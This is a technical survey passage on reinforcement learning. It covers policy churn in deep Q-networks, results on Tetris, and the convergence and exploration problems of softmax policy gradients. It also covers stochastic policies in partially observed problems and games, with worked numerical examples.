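Neural networks can approximate values far more closely than one or two features can, but *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that their greedy policies are not steadier. The paper measures the change from one policy to the next in a state as half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. For greedy policies, this is 1 if the chosen action changes and 0 if it does not, so the average over states is the share of states in which the agent would now act differently.

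In a typical run of DQN on Atari games, about 10% of states had a new greedy action after a single update. Over 10 million updates, that amounts to about a million changes per state. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

Late in training, when the scores no longer changed, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states, so most of this churn did not improve the policy.

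To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the training at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of the training data, and also when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns. It fell sharply only when they froze most of the network, so that the agent learned only a linear function of fixed features. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the others also reduced it. They concluded that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

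They do not think Bertsekas's oscillation causes the churn, because that oscillation occurs when approximators are too limited to represent the values, and deeper and wider networks churned more.

Churn even helped the agent explore. When Schaul and colleagues switched off the random actions of ε-greedy exploration after the first 2% of training, Double DQN still did well in many games, because the changing greedy policy tried enough different actions. When they kept the random actions but let the agent act on its target network, which changes only every 120,000 frames, performance sometimes fell. Without either source of variety, it often collapsed. Much less churn would have been enough, since an agent that copied its acting policy from the network being trained about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

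Sutton and colleagues were right that greedy actions switch easily, and in deep networks they switch far more often than practitioners expected. But these agents still reached high scores. Schaul and colleagues suggest that many of the policies an agent passes through have practically the same value, for instance because making two moves in either order leads to the same place.

### Reducing churn

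Later work has found that reducing churn often helps. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) added a penalty to the training loss that discourages each update from changing the network's outputs for a second, randomly chosen set of states. With the penalty, Double DQN learned faster and scored higher on a set of simplified Atari games. This is consistent with the exploration result, since the penalty reduces churn without removing it and the agent still took random actions.

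Tang and Berseth also found churn in PPO, which follows a policy gradient. PPO limits how far the action probabilities can move in the states it is training on, but the same update can move them much further in other states. A policy that is smooth in its parameters can still change abruptly, because one update to a neural network moves many outputs at once. The penalty improved PPO in most of the simulated robot tasks tested, and the benefit was large for bigger networks. With networks four times as wide as usual, the average return rose from 3,014 to 4,917 for a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid.

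Another remedy is to change the policy less often. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes how PPO failed in Four Rooms, a small maze. It began changing its policy while its value estimates were still poor. The new policy avoided some rarely visited areas whose values were too high, so the agent never collected the data that would have corrected those values. Its performance collapsed after about 80 rounds. A method that kept the policy fixed until the estimates stabilised found the optimal policy.

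Softmax policies also allow direct control over the size of the change. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) proved that two softmax policies with the same temperature differ by a KL divergence of at most 2κ if that temperature is at least the largest difference between their values for the same action, divided by κ. If two actions with values of 1.00 and 1.01 swap values, the largest difference is 0.01. For κ = 0.1, the required temperature is then 0.1, and the first action's probability rises only from 0.475 to 0.525.

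Hussing and colleagues used this to make separate training runs produce similar policies. They took the disagreement between two critics in one run as a proxy for the difference between runs. On 18 simulated control tasks, the divergence between runs fell by two orders of magnitude with no loss of final performance, although learning took somewhat more data. They did not test the method on successive updates within a run, but the theorem applies to any two sets of action values.

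### Tetris

Tetris was the main evidence that oscillation does serious harm in practice. In the version most researchers use, the player sees only the current piece and chooses its column and orientation. The score is the number of completed lines. The board of 20 rows and 10 columns has about 10⁶⁰ configurations, so the agent needs function approximation. It usually rates each placement with a weighted sum of features and chooses the one with the highest sum.

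In 1996 Bertsekas and Sergey Ioffe introduced 22 features, mainly the heights of the columns, the differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes. Others then used the same features with different methods. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, list the scores:

| Method, all with the 22 features | Lines per game |
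|---|---|
| Policy iteration with temporal differences | 3,200 |
| The same, after correction of a programming error | 4,000 |
| Linear programming | 4,700 |
| Kakade's natural policy gradient | 6,800 |
| Approximate Newton method for policies | 14,000 |
| Cross-entropy search over the weights | 350,000 |

The cross-entropy method does not estimate values. István Szita and András Lőrincz applied it to Tetris in 2006. They drew 100 weight vectors from a normal distribution and played one game with each, then refitted the distribution to the ten best and repeated. They also added noise to the distribution's spread so that it would not narrow too soon.

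Bertsekas argued that the temporal-difference methods were oscillating between poor policies. This fits the original experiments, in which the score rose quickly and then collapsed. He put random search with the same features even higher, at 600,000 to 900,000 lines. But the 910,000 lines reported in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy* (Thiery and Scherrer, 2009) came from controllers with additional features on a shorter board.

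Thiery and Scherrer also repeated the original search ten times for each noise setting. With constant noise, every run ended between 100,000 and 200,000 lines. With noise that decreased over time, the runs ended between 5,000 and 250,000. Without noise, they reached only 100 to 3,000 lines, no better than the temporal-difference methods. Searching the weights directly was therefore not enough, and the search also needed noise to keep exploring.

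The policy gradient result also makes Bertsekas's explanation harder to accept. Kakade's method takes limited steps, so it should not jump between distant policies, yet its score was of the same order as the greedy methods' scores. Bertsekas suggested that related phenomena might affect gradient methods too.

Wagner tested the explanation directly. With a suitable softmax temperature, policy iteration on the 22 features no longer collapsed, but its scores still levelled off far below those of the cross-entropy method. One version briefly reached about 50,000 lines after only two rounds. In several runs he saw conditions that could cause oscillation, but with well-chosen settings the oscillations were mostly temporary.

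All the methods he tried shared a numerical problem. They fit the weights by solving a system of linear equations, whose condition number measures how much a small relative error in the data can grow in the solution. With the advantage-type critic, the condition number was typically above 10⁹ by the time learning stagnated, so an error of one part in a billion could change the weights completely. Runs with higher discount factors had worse condition numbers and lower scores.

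Wagner concluded that numerical instability, perhaps together with too little exploration, was the more likely cause for both greedy and gradient methods. His evidence for instability is weaker than his evidence against oscillation. Lowering the discount factor also changes the agent's objective, so comparing results across discount factors does not isolate the numerical effect.

### A greedy method that plays well

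Gabillon and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their values. To test it they used classification-based modified policy iteration (CBMPI), which represents the policy separately from the value function. Each round has three steps:

1. From a large sample of boards, the agent tries every placement, follows its current policy for a few more moves and adds the estimated value of the final board. This gives an estimate of each placement's action value.
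2. It fits a value function to the results, for use in the next round.
3. It searches for the policy weights that lose the least estimated value compared with the best placement on each board.

The third step is a greedy step, but the agent has to find the best approximation to the greedy policy among the policies it can represent. Gabillon and colleagues also ran a version without the value function. Apart from one comparison with the old features, they used nine features, most of which the programmer Pierre Dellacherie had designed for a controller he tuned by hand:

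| Method | Small board, 22 features | Small board, nine features | Full board, nine features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based policy iteration | 350 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | 500 | 3,000 | 20 million |
| CBMPI without a value function | about 500 | 3,400 | 12 million |
| CBMPI | about 500 | 4,300 | 21 million |

On the full board, CBMPI matched the cross-entropy method with about a sixth of the simulated moves, 256 million against 1.7 billion. Its best controller averaged 51 million lines, the highest published score at the time. CBMPI was helped by its sample of boards, which came from games played by an earlier controller that was already very good.

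These results count against the idea that greedy steps caused the poor scores. CBMPI takes a full greedy step every round and does nothing to prevent oscillation, yet it completed thousands of times as many lines as the value-based method. The choice of features also mattered a great deal for the cross-entropy method, which went from hundreds of thousands of lines to tens of millions when Thiery and Scherrer gave it better ones. The same features hardly improved the value-based method's scores on the small board.

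### Are policies simpler than values?

The same features might suit policies better because a Tetris policy only has to put the best placement first, and many different sets of scores produce the same order. A value function has to predict how many more lines the agent will complete, which can be in the millions. The weights that predict future lines most accurately may therefore rank the placements badly, even if other weights on the same features would rank them well.

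However, this cannot explain all of the Tetris scores. Kakade's softmax policies used the same 22 features as the cross-entropy search, so they could come arbitrarily close to a controller that completes hundreds of thousands of lines, but his method did not find such a policy.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that policies are much simpler than values in some problems. They measured a function's complexity by the size and depth of the logic circuit or neural network needed to compute it. In one class of problems, a network with a fixed number of layers and moderate width can represent the optimal policy, but under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no such network can represent the optimal values.

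Suppose an agent must carry out a long calculation one step at a time and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is "yes". The best action is easy to identify because it is always to do the next step, but knowing the value of the starting state requires knowing the answer to the whole calculation.

In a second class, Feng and Zhong built hard search problems into the task, so that choosing the right action requires solving one. The optimal policy and the optimal values are then both NP-complete, meaning they are as hard to compute as a large family of problems with no known efficient solution. When there are only a few actions, the optimal policy cannot be much harder to compute than the optimal action values, because an agent that can compute Q∗ needs only to compare a few numbers to find the best action.

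## Does following the gradient reach a good policy?

Following the gradient can lead to a poor policy, even though small steps avoid the abrupt switches of a greedy policy. In the two-state problem, whenever p starts below 1/8, the slope 8p − 1 is negative, so gradient ascent lowers p until the agent always stops, with a return of 1 instead of 4.

### Shared parameters and local optima

The cause is the parameter that the two states share, since the agent can't improve in B without first doing worse in A. With separate probabilities, p₁ in A and p₂ in B, the return is

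J = 1 − p₁ + 4p₁p₂.

The slope in p₂ is 4p₁, so p₂ rises as long as the agent sometimes reaches B. The slope in p₁ is 4p₂ − 1, which is also positive once p₂ passes 1/4. Suppose the agent has separate softmax scores for each state, takes very small steps and starts with both probabilities at 0.1. Then p₁ falls to about 0.05 before both probabilities rise to 1.

Function approximation makes some sharing unavoidable, but not all sharing does harm. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, compared small problems with a single state, which researchers call bandits. The agent knows the rewards exactly, and its softmax policy has two parameters, u and v, for four actions:

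| Reward of the action | Score in the first problem | Score in the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −2v | −2v |
| 8 | −u | v |
| 7 | v | −u |
| 6 | 2u | 2u |

In the first problem, gradient ascent with a suitable step size reaches the best action from any starting point. In the second, it can get stuck on the action worth 8. A large v gives that action a high score and the best action a very low one. Lowering v would first shift probability to the actions worth 7 and 6, so the return would fall before it could rise.

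The best linear fit to the rewards is about equally bad in both problems, so approximation error does not explain the difference. The order of the actions comes closer to explaining it. In the first problem, u = v = −1 gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which are in the same order as the rewards, but no choice of u and v matches the order of the rewards in the second.

Another of their examples shows that the right order is still not enough. Three actions have rewards of 12, 8 and 4 and scores of 8u, 2u + 5v and 2u + v. Setting u = 1.5 and v = 1 reproduces the rewards exactly, yet the agent can get stuck on the action worth 8. If it almost always takes that action and the worst action is the next most likely, the gradient raises v to make the worst action less likely. Each unit of v raises the middle action's score by 4 relative to the worst action but by 5 relative to the best, so the best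 action's probability falls even faster than the worst's.

The natural gradient has a simpler condition. According to *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), it reaches the best action in such bandits if and only if the least-squares fit to the rewards ranks that action first. In the second four-action problem, the fit is 4, −2, −1 and 2, which ranks the best action first, so the natural gradient reaches it even though the ordinary gradient can fail.

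### Plateaus

If every state has its own softmax scores, no parameters are shared, but learning can still be very slow. The slope of J with respect to the score of action a in state s is

d(s) π(a|s) Adv(s, a).

This is zero under an optimal policy. It is also close to zero if the agent rarely visits s or rarely takes a, even if the advantage of a is large.

Suppose a state has two actions, one worth 1 more than the other, and let x be the gap between their scores. If the better action has probability p, the slope of J in x is p(1 − p). The natural gradient is 1 for every p. The table gives the time that each method needs to raise p to 0.5, measured as the step size multiplied by the number of iterations, for small steps:

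| Starting p | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 13.8 |

With a step size of 0.1, the third row means about 10,000 iterations for the ordinary gradient and 69 for the natural gradient.

Learning with the ordinary gradient also slows down near the best policy, because of the factor 1 − p. The remaining loss, 1 − p, shrinks at a rate of about (1 − p)², so it is roughly 1/t after time t. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 900 more units of time.

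### Convergence with exact gradients

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved that following the gradient leads to the best policy for softmax policies with a separate score for every action in every state. The convergence proofs of 1999 had not shown this. The 2019 proof assumes that the agent knows the exact gradient, takes small enough steps, and has some chance of starting an episode in each state. Under these conditions, the value of every state converges to its optimum, whatever the initial scores.

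The main difficulty in the proof is that a vanishing gradient doesn't imply a good policy. With small enough steps the values never fall, so they approach a limit. If some action still had a positive advantage in that limit, its probability would have to go to zero for the gradient to vanish. Agarwal and colleagues showed that this can't happen under the updates. They did not prove a rate of convergence, but suspected that convergence was exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

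Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, found the rate. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the loss after t iterations is at most

1/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. They also proved that, in the long run, the ordinary gradient cannot do better than a constant divided by t if its step sizes are at most 1.

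The constant c can be tiny. Mei and colleagues compared two starting policies on a problem with three actions, whose rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With initial probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the agent was close to the best policy after 100 iterations. With 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it needed more than 7,000. In the second case, the score of the second-best action initially rises more than four times as fast as that of the best, because the agent takes the second-best action five times as often. Once the agent nearly always takes the second-best action, the best action's score rises slowly, because that action has a very low probability and an advantage of only 0.1.

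In a bandit, starting with equal probabilities avoids this problem because the best action's probability then never falls. With several states it can still fall, because the best action in one state may look bad until the agent has learned what to do in another. In the two-state problem, if both probabilities start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, "go" looks bad in A for much longer, and p₁ falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹² before it recovers. The agent then almost never reaches B, so learning there nearly stops, and reaching a good policy takes more than a trillion units of time. The natural gradient raises p₁ to one half in about 3 units.

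*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem in which such delays multiply. In each main state along a chain, the agent can collect about 0.5 at once or move towards the beginning of the chain, where the best policy earns almost 1. Moving is the better choice only after the agent has learned to act well in the earlier states. Until then, the gradient keeps making the move less likely, so the agent later has to raise its probability from a very low value.

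As a result, the learning time for each state is at least roughly the learning time two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, a time of 1,000 for one state becomes 32,000 two states later, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. With |S| states and step size α, the number of iterations needed to bring the average loss below 0.07 is at least

(c₁/α) |S|^k, where k = 2^(c₂/(1 − γ))

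and c₁ and c₂ are constants. This holds even though the agent has exact gradients, at most three actions per state, a uniform starting policy and an equal chance of starting in any state.

The theorem describes an artificial worst case. It applies when γ is above 0.96 and the number of states is at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶. For γ = 0.99, that is 10¹² times the constant. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence for this method, but it doesn't show that ordinary problems are this hard.

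### States the agent rarely reaches

Agarwal and colleagues' theorem requires every state to be a possible starting state. Mei and colleagues showed that the theorem can fail without this condition. In their counterexample, every action leaves the agent in the same state, so the gradient is zero for any state the agent never starts in, and it never learns to act there.

Most tasks have a fixed starting point, and the agent has to find the useful states itself. Agarwal and colleagues measure this difficulty by dividing the share of time the best policy spends in each state by the probability that training starts there. The largest of these ratios is the distribution mismatch coefficient, and several of their bounds grow with its square. If training always starts in one state and the best policy visits others, the coefficient is infinite and these bounds are useless.

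The gradient can be extremely small in a chain of H + 2 states with four actions and a reward only at the far end. If the one action that leads forward has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the length of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) when H is large. For H = 1,000, that is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of J to escape flat regions do not help.

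*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with L rows and L columns. At each step it moves down one row and chooses left or right, and it reaches the goal only by going right every time. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/L. For L = 20, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes.

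Even an exact gradient starts in the wrong direction here. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. If the random agent goes right at the first step, it has a one in 524,288 chance of reaching the goal, so the expected reward is about 0.000002. The penalty for going right is 0.0005, which is much larger, so the gradient makes going right less likely at first.

### Gradients from samples

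An agent rarely knows the exact gradient and has to estimate it from its own actions. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) showed that following the sampled softmax gradient still leads to the best action with a small constant step size, without regularisation or other noise control. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant step size, provided that no two actions have the same average reward.

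This is because the agent never commits completely to one action. After it takes action a, the change in that action's score contains the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as the action becomes more likely. Even if the agent kept taking the same action, the total probability of the others would fall no faster than about 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent will eventually try another action with probability 1. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and it covers only bandits.

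The natural gradient lacks this protection. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) showed that methods that converge faster with exact gradients can fail when the agent samples actions from its own policy. In its simplest sampled form, the natural gradient adds αR/π(a) to the score of the action taken, where R is the reward. Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0.5, both start with probability 0.5, and α = 1. Each time the agent chooses the worse action, that action's score rises by at least 0.5, so the better action's probability shrinks exponentially if the agent keeps choosing the worse one. In about 24% of runs, the agent never tries the better action. A value baseline and shrinking step sizes can restore convergence.

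Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, studied agents that already strongly favour a poor action, which can result from noisy updates, a change in the environment or earlier training on a different task. The average sampled update is then close to zero, and so is its variance, so noise doesn't move the agent away from that action either. Their alternative estimator changes only the score of the chosen action, by the reward minus a baseline, without the factor 1 − π(a). If the baseline equals the average reward, the average update stays the same, but noisy rewards now make the score drift randomly until the agent tries another action. A baseline that is too high pushes the action probabilities towards being equal. In their experiments on bandits and longer tasks, this estimator performed as well as the usual one or better.

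### Entropy bonuses, natural gradients and better starts

The two-action problem with p = 0.001 shows what the common remedies do:

| Method, with exact gradients | Time to reach p = 0.5 | Final p |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1,013 | 1 |
| With entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 641 | 0.99995 |
| With entropy bonus, τ = 1 | 154 | 0.73 |
| Natural gradient | 6.9 | 1 |

An entropy bonus with weight τ changes the slope from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)(1 − τx). At the start x is −6.9, so τ = 0.1 makes the slope only 1.69 times as large, and it stays small because p(1 − p) is small. A larger τ shortens the plateau but makes the final policy more random.

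The bonus helps more in the last part of learning. Mei and colleagues proved that, with separate scores, the loss in the regularised objective shrinks exponentially instead of as 1/t. The agent could then switch the bonus off to reach the unregularised optimum, but in their analysis for bandits, the phase before the switch may need a number of iterations proportional to e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. They also point out that the bonus does not solve the exploration problem. It rewards randomness equally whether the agent knows a situation well or not at all. In DeepSea, a completely random agent collects the largest possible bonus and still almost never finds the goal.

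Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extended the exponential rate to continuous states and actions, with scores that are weighted sums of features. They assume that the same features can represent the regularised action values of every policy, apart from a constant in each state. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is then the Fisher matrix times the difference between the parameters that represent the current action values and the agent's parameters. As long as the Fisher matrix stays well away from zero, the gradient can vanish only when the two sets of parameters agree, which happens at the regularised optimum. Further conditions on the features ensure that it does stay away from zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the action values will not always hold in practice.

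A penalty can also be harsher on small probabilities. The entropy bonus in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of actions, so giving up an action entirely reduces the bonus by a limited amount. Agarwal and colleagues instead used a log barrier, which penalises the average of −ln π(a|s) and grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. They proved that the number of iterations needed with this penalty grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the horizon and the required accuracy. Their bound still depends on the distribution mismatch coefficient.

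Labbi and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax policy with a power function and used a matching bonus. For sampled gradients, they proved a polynomial bound on the number of episodes, whereas their bound for softmax with an entropy bonus is exponential. Even so, halving the permitted loss multiplies the polynomial bound by about 4,000 at best. The bound also requires training to start in every state with some probability. A version of PPO with this change learned faster than standard PPO on the larger DeepSea grids, even though training there always starts in the same state.

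The natural gradient removes the plateau when the advantages are exact. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within ε of the optimal return after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations, regardless of the number of states or actions. This bound is 20,000 iterations for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. But, as in Kakade's two-state example, the agent must already have explored to know the exact advantages.

A starting policy that already takes useful actions reasonably often avoids both the plateau and the search for reward. Pretraining gives language models such a start. It does not help with actions that the starting policy almost never takes, and Garg and colleagues' example shows that training on a different task can make those actions rarer.

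### Exploration in value-based control

Q-learning's guarantee similarly requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and common exploration rules may take far too long to do this. In the 20-row DeepSea, an ε-greedy agent soon learns that going right is penalised. With ε = 0.1, it then goes right with probability 0.05 at each step, so the chance of doing so 20 times in a row is about 10⁻²⁶, much lower than if it acted at random.

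Q-learning is off-policy, so a separate policy can do the exploring. Once an episode succeeds, replaying its recorded steps is enough to pass the value of the goal back to the start. But a policy gradient agent with a small step size that succeeds once by chance becomes only slightly more likely to repeat the successful actions.

Action values can also direct exploration. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX solve their chain with a polynomial number of samples. R-MAX treats any action it has not tried enough as leading to the highest possible reward, so acting greedily makes the agent seek out those actions. The 20-row DeepSea has 210 positions with two actions each. If the agent knows that the moves are deterministic, it needs to try each action only once. It tries at least one new action in every episode until none is left within reach, so it finds the goal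 within 420 episodes. This approach needs a separate record for each state, which is impossible in large problems.

*PC-PG* (2020) applies the same idea to policy gradient methods. It keeps a collection of earlier policies, uses them to bring the agent to a wide range of starting states, and adds a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. It has guarantees for MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

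## When the best policy has to be random

Sutton and colleagues also objected that greedy policies are deterministic, while the best policy is often random. This objection does not apply to a fully observed MDP with finitely many states and actions, because such an MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

If several states look the same to the agent, or if an opponent can adapt to the agent's policy, a random policy can do better than every deterministic one.

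### States that look alike

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* gives the example of a corridor with three states in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts in state 1, on the left, and receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. In states 1 and 3, the actions "left" and "right" move the agent in those directions, except that "left" in state 1 leaves it where it is. In state 2, the two actions are reversed. The agent can't tell the states apart, so its policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing "right".

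The state values satisfy

V₁ = −1 + pV₂ + (1 − p)V₁

V₂ = −1 + pV₁ + (1 − p)V₃

V₃ = −1 + (1 − p)V₂.

The first equation gives V₁ = V₂ − 1/p. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives V₂ = −(3 − p)/(p(1 − p)). The expected return from the start is therefore

J(p) = V₁ = −2(2 − p)/(p(1 − p)).

Its derivative is zero when p² − 4p + 2 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59.

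| Policy | p | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always "left" or always "right" | 0 or 1 | never reaches the goal |
| ε-greedy, favouring "left", ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | −82.1 |
| ε-greedy, favouring "right", ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | −44.2 |
| Even odds | 0.5 | −12.0 |
| Best policy | 0.59 | −11.7 |

An agent that always goes left never leaves state 1, and one that always goes right moves back and forth between states 1 and 2. The ε-greedy agents get through only because of their occasional random actions. Most of the improvement comes from being random at all, since choosing each action by coin toss takes only 0.3 more steps on average than the best policy.

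The policy gradient theorem applies here unchanged, because p is a parameter that three states share. REINFORCE can update p without identifying the state, since it uses only the actions and the returns that follow them. In Sutton and Barto's test, with a well-chosen step size, its average return approached the best value within 1,000 episodes.

Value-based methods treat the three states as one. One-step Q-learning learns to prefer "right", because "right" sometimes ends the episode and "left" never does, and an ε-greedy agent then gets a return of −44. Averaging full returns instead of bootstrapping does not help. Whichever action the agent favours, the other appears better, by about 18 when the other is "left" and about 19 when it is "right", so the agent keeps switching between the policies that return −44 and −82.

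In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan pointed out that reinforcement learning theory was limited to fully observed problems, although many real tasks are not fully observed. They proposed including random policies in the search. In a companion paper, Jaakkola and colleagues gave an algorithm for improving such policies and showed that it remains tractable even though the policies form a continuous range.

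### Memory as an alternative

A defender of value-based control can reply that the agent in the corridor needs memory more than randomness. If it counts its steps, it can go "right", "left", "right" and reach the goal with a return of −3, far better than −11.7. More generally, an agent with a model of its environment can track the probability of being in each hidden state, given its past observations and actions. These probabilities can serve as a fully observed state, and a deterministic policy based on them is again good enough.

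In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh describe methods that estimate the hidden state from memory as notoriously computationally demanding, so they studied random policies without memory.

Value-based methods without memory can also do better than the corridor example suggests. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that when part of the state is hidden, Q-learning often performs poorly, but Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that relies more on observed rewards, often performs very well. It also cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. Policy gradient methods don't avoid this difficulty, since in general they lead only to a local optimum.

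### Randomness from a softmax over values

A value-based agent can also act randomly without separate policy parameters, by sampling actions from a softmax of its action values. However, the probabilities then depend only on the differences between the values and on the temperature τ, so they may not be the right mixture for the problem.

In the corridor, a softmax over action values cannot stay at the best policy. The slope of J with respect to p equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the average difference in value between "right" and "left". At the best p the slope is zero, so the two actions have the same average value, about −10.1. A softmax gives equal values equal probabilities at every temperature, which would move p from 0.59 to 0.5. This illustrates Wagner's result that soft-greedy methods generally cannot settle on an optimal random policy.

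At τ = 1, an agent that gradually updates its values settles at p ≈ 0.56, where the return is only 0.04 below the best. Lowering the temperature during training would bring the agent closer to the best return, but Sutton and Barto note that the schedule, or even the initial temperature, is hard to choose without knowing the true action values in advance.

A softmax policy trained by gradient avoids this problem because its scores are not estimates of anything. Training can settle on whatever gap between the scores gives the best mixture of actions, or keep widening the gap if the best policy is deterministic.

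### Playing against an opponent

Memory does not remove the need for randomness when an opponent can adapt. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Let u be the first player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails, and let v be the same for the second player. The first player's expected winnings are

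J = uv.

A first player who always shows heads has u = 1. An opponent who notices this can always show tails and win every round. If the first player shows heads 60% of the time, u = 0.2, and an opponent who always shows tails wins 0.2 pennies per round on average. Only u = 0 gives the opponent nothing to exploit. A deterministic rule that depends on earlier rounds is no safer, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict its next choice.

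The pair u = v = 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. As in the corridor, the action values do not determine the right mixture. Against an opponent with v = 0, heads and tails are both worth 0, so every policy does equally well.

A policy gradient can represent the equilibrium but may not find it. If both players follow their own gradients with step size α, the updates are

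u ← u + αv

v ← v − αu.

When the first player favours heads, the second shifts towards tails, the first follows, and the second then shifts back towards heads. Each round of updates multiplies u² + v², the players' squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + α², so they circle the equilibrium while slowly moving away from it. With α = 0.1, their distance from it grows by 64% in 100 updates. Smaller steps slow this drift but do not reverse it.

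An entropy bonus can stop the cycling. Near even odds, a bonus with weight τ adds approximately −τu to the first player's slope and −τv to the second's. The squared distance is then multiplied at each update by

(1 − ατ)² + α²,

which is below 1 if α is less than 2τ/(1 + τ²), or about 2τ for a small bonus. With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 39% in 100 updates. With the same bonus and α = 0.5, it grows again. The bonus therefore has to be strong enough for the step size.

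In matching pennies the bonus doesn't move the equilibrium, because even odds are also the most random policy. In most games it pulls the players away from the equilibrium, so it has to shrink during training, and the step size has to shrink with it. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) contains the first proof that a policy gradient method in self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium in two-player games with hidden information. The guarantee is for the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

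### A test of policy gradients in games

Because of the cycling, many researchers turned to methods from game theory. Fictitious play repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies. Double oracle instead trains each new best response against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) adds up, for every decision, how much better a player would have done with each action, and favours the actions with the highest totals. The average of its policies approaches an equilibrium.

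Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that ordinary policy gradient methods would do as well if researchers tuned them properly. Their starting point was magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023 that chooses the new policy π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π, ρ) − (1/α) KL(π, π_old),

where ρ is a fixed reference policy. If ρ is uniform, the second term acts like an entropy bonus. The third limits the size of the step, and without the second the result is the natural gradient update for a softmax policy with separate scores. PPO also raises expected return, usually has an entropy bonus and limits its steps, so Rudolph and colleagues saw no reason why it should fail where this method succeeds.

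Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games: Liar's Dice, versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves, and variants of those two in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses a turn. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, which are the situations a player can distinguish. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three runs each, then ran the best five settings ten more times, totalling 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

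The measure was exploitability, the average winnings of the best possible opponent when it plays each side half the time. It is 0 at an equilibrium and 1 if that opponent always wins. Most earlier studies had either calculated exploitability only for tiny games or compared algorithms by playing them against each other, which can be misleading when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third policy gradient method performed about equally well and did best overall. The fictitious-play method came close in a few cases. The CFR-based method was never competitive. The double-oracle method rarely was, and in the four board games at least half of its settings had an exploitability of about 0.99 or more. PPO may have looked weak before because its entropy weight was too low. The best entropy weights were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software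 libraries are 0 to 0.01.

This supports policy gradients with enough regularisation, but it does not directly compare them with value-based control. The fictitious-play and double-oracle methods used DQN to find best responses, then combined these into random policies. Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, that four of the five games are similar, and that other settings or longer training might change the ranking. Hidden information also does not always make randomness necessary. In ordinary 3×3 Dark Hex, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins.

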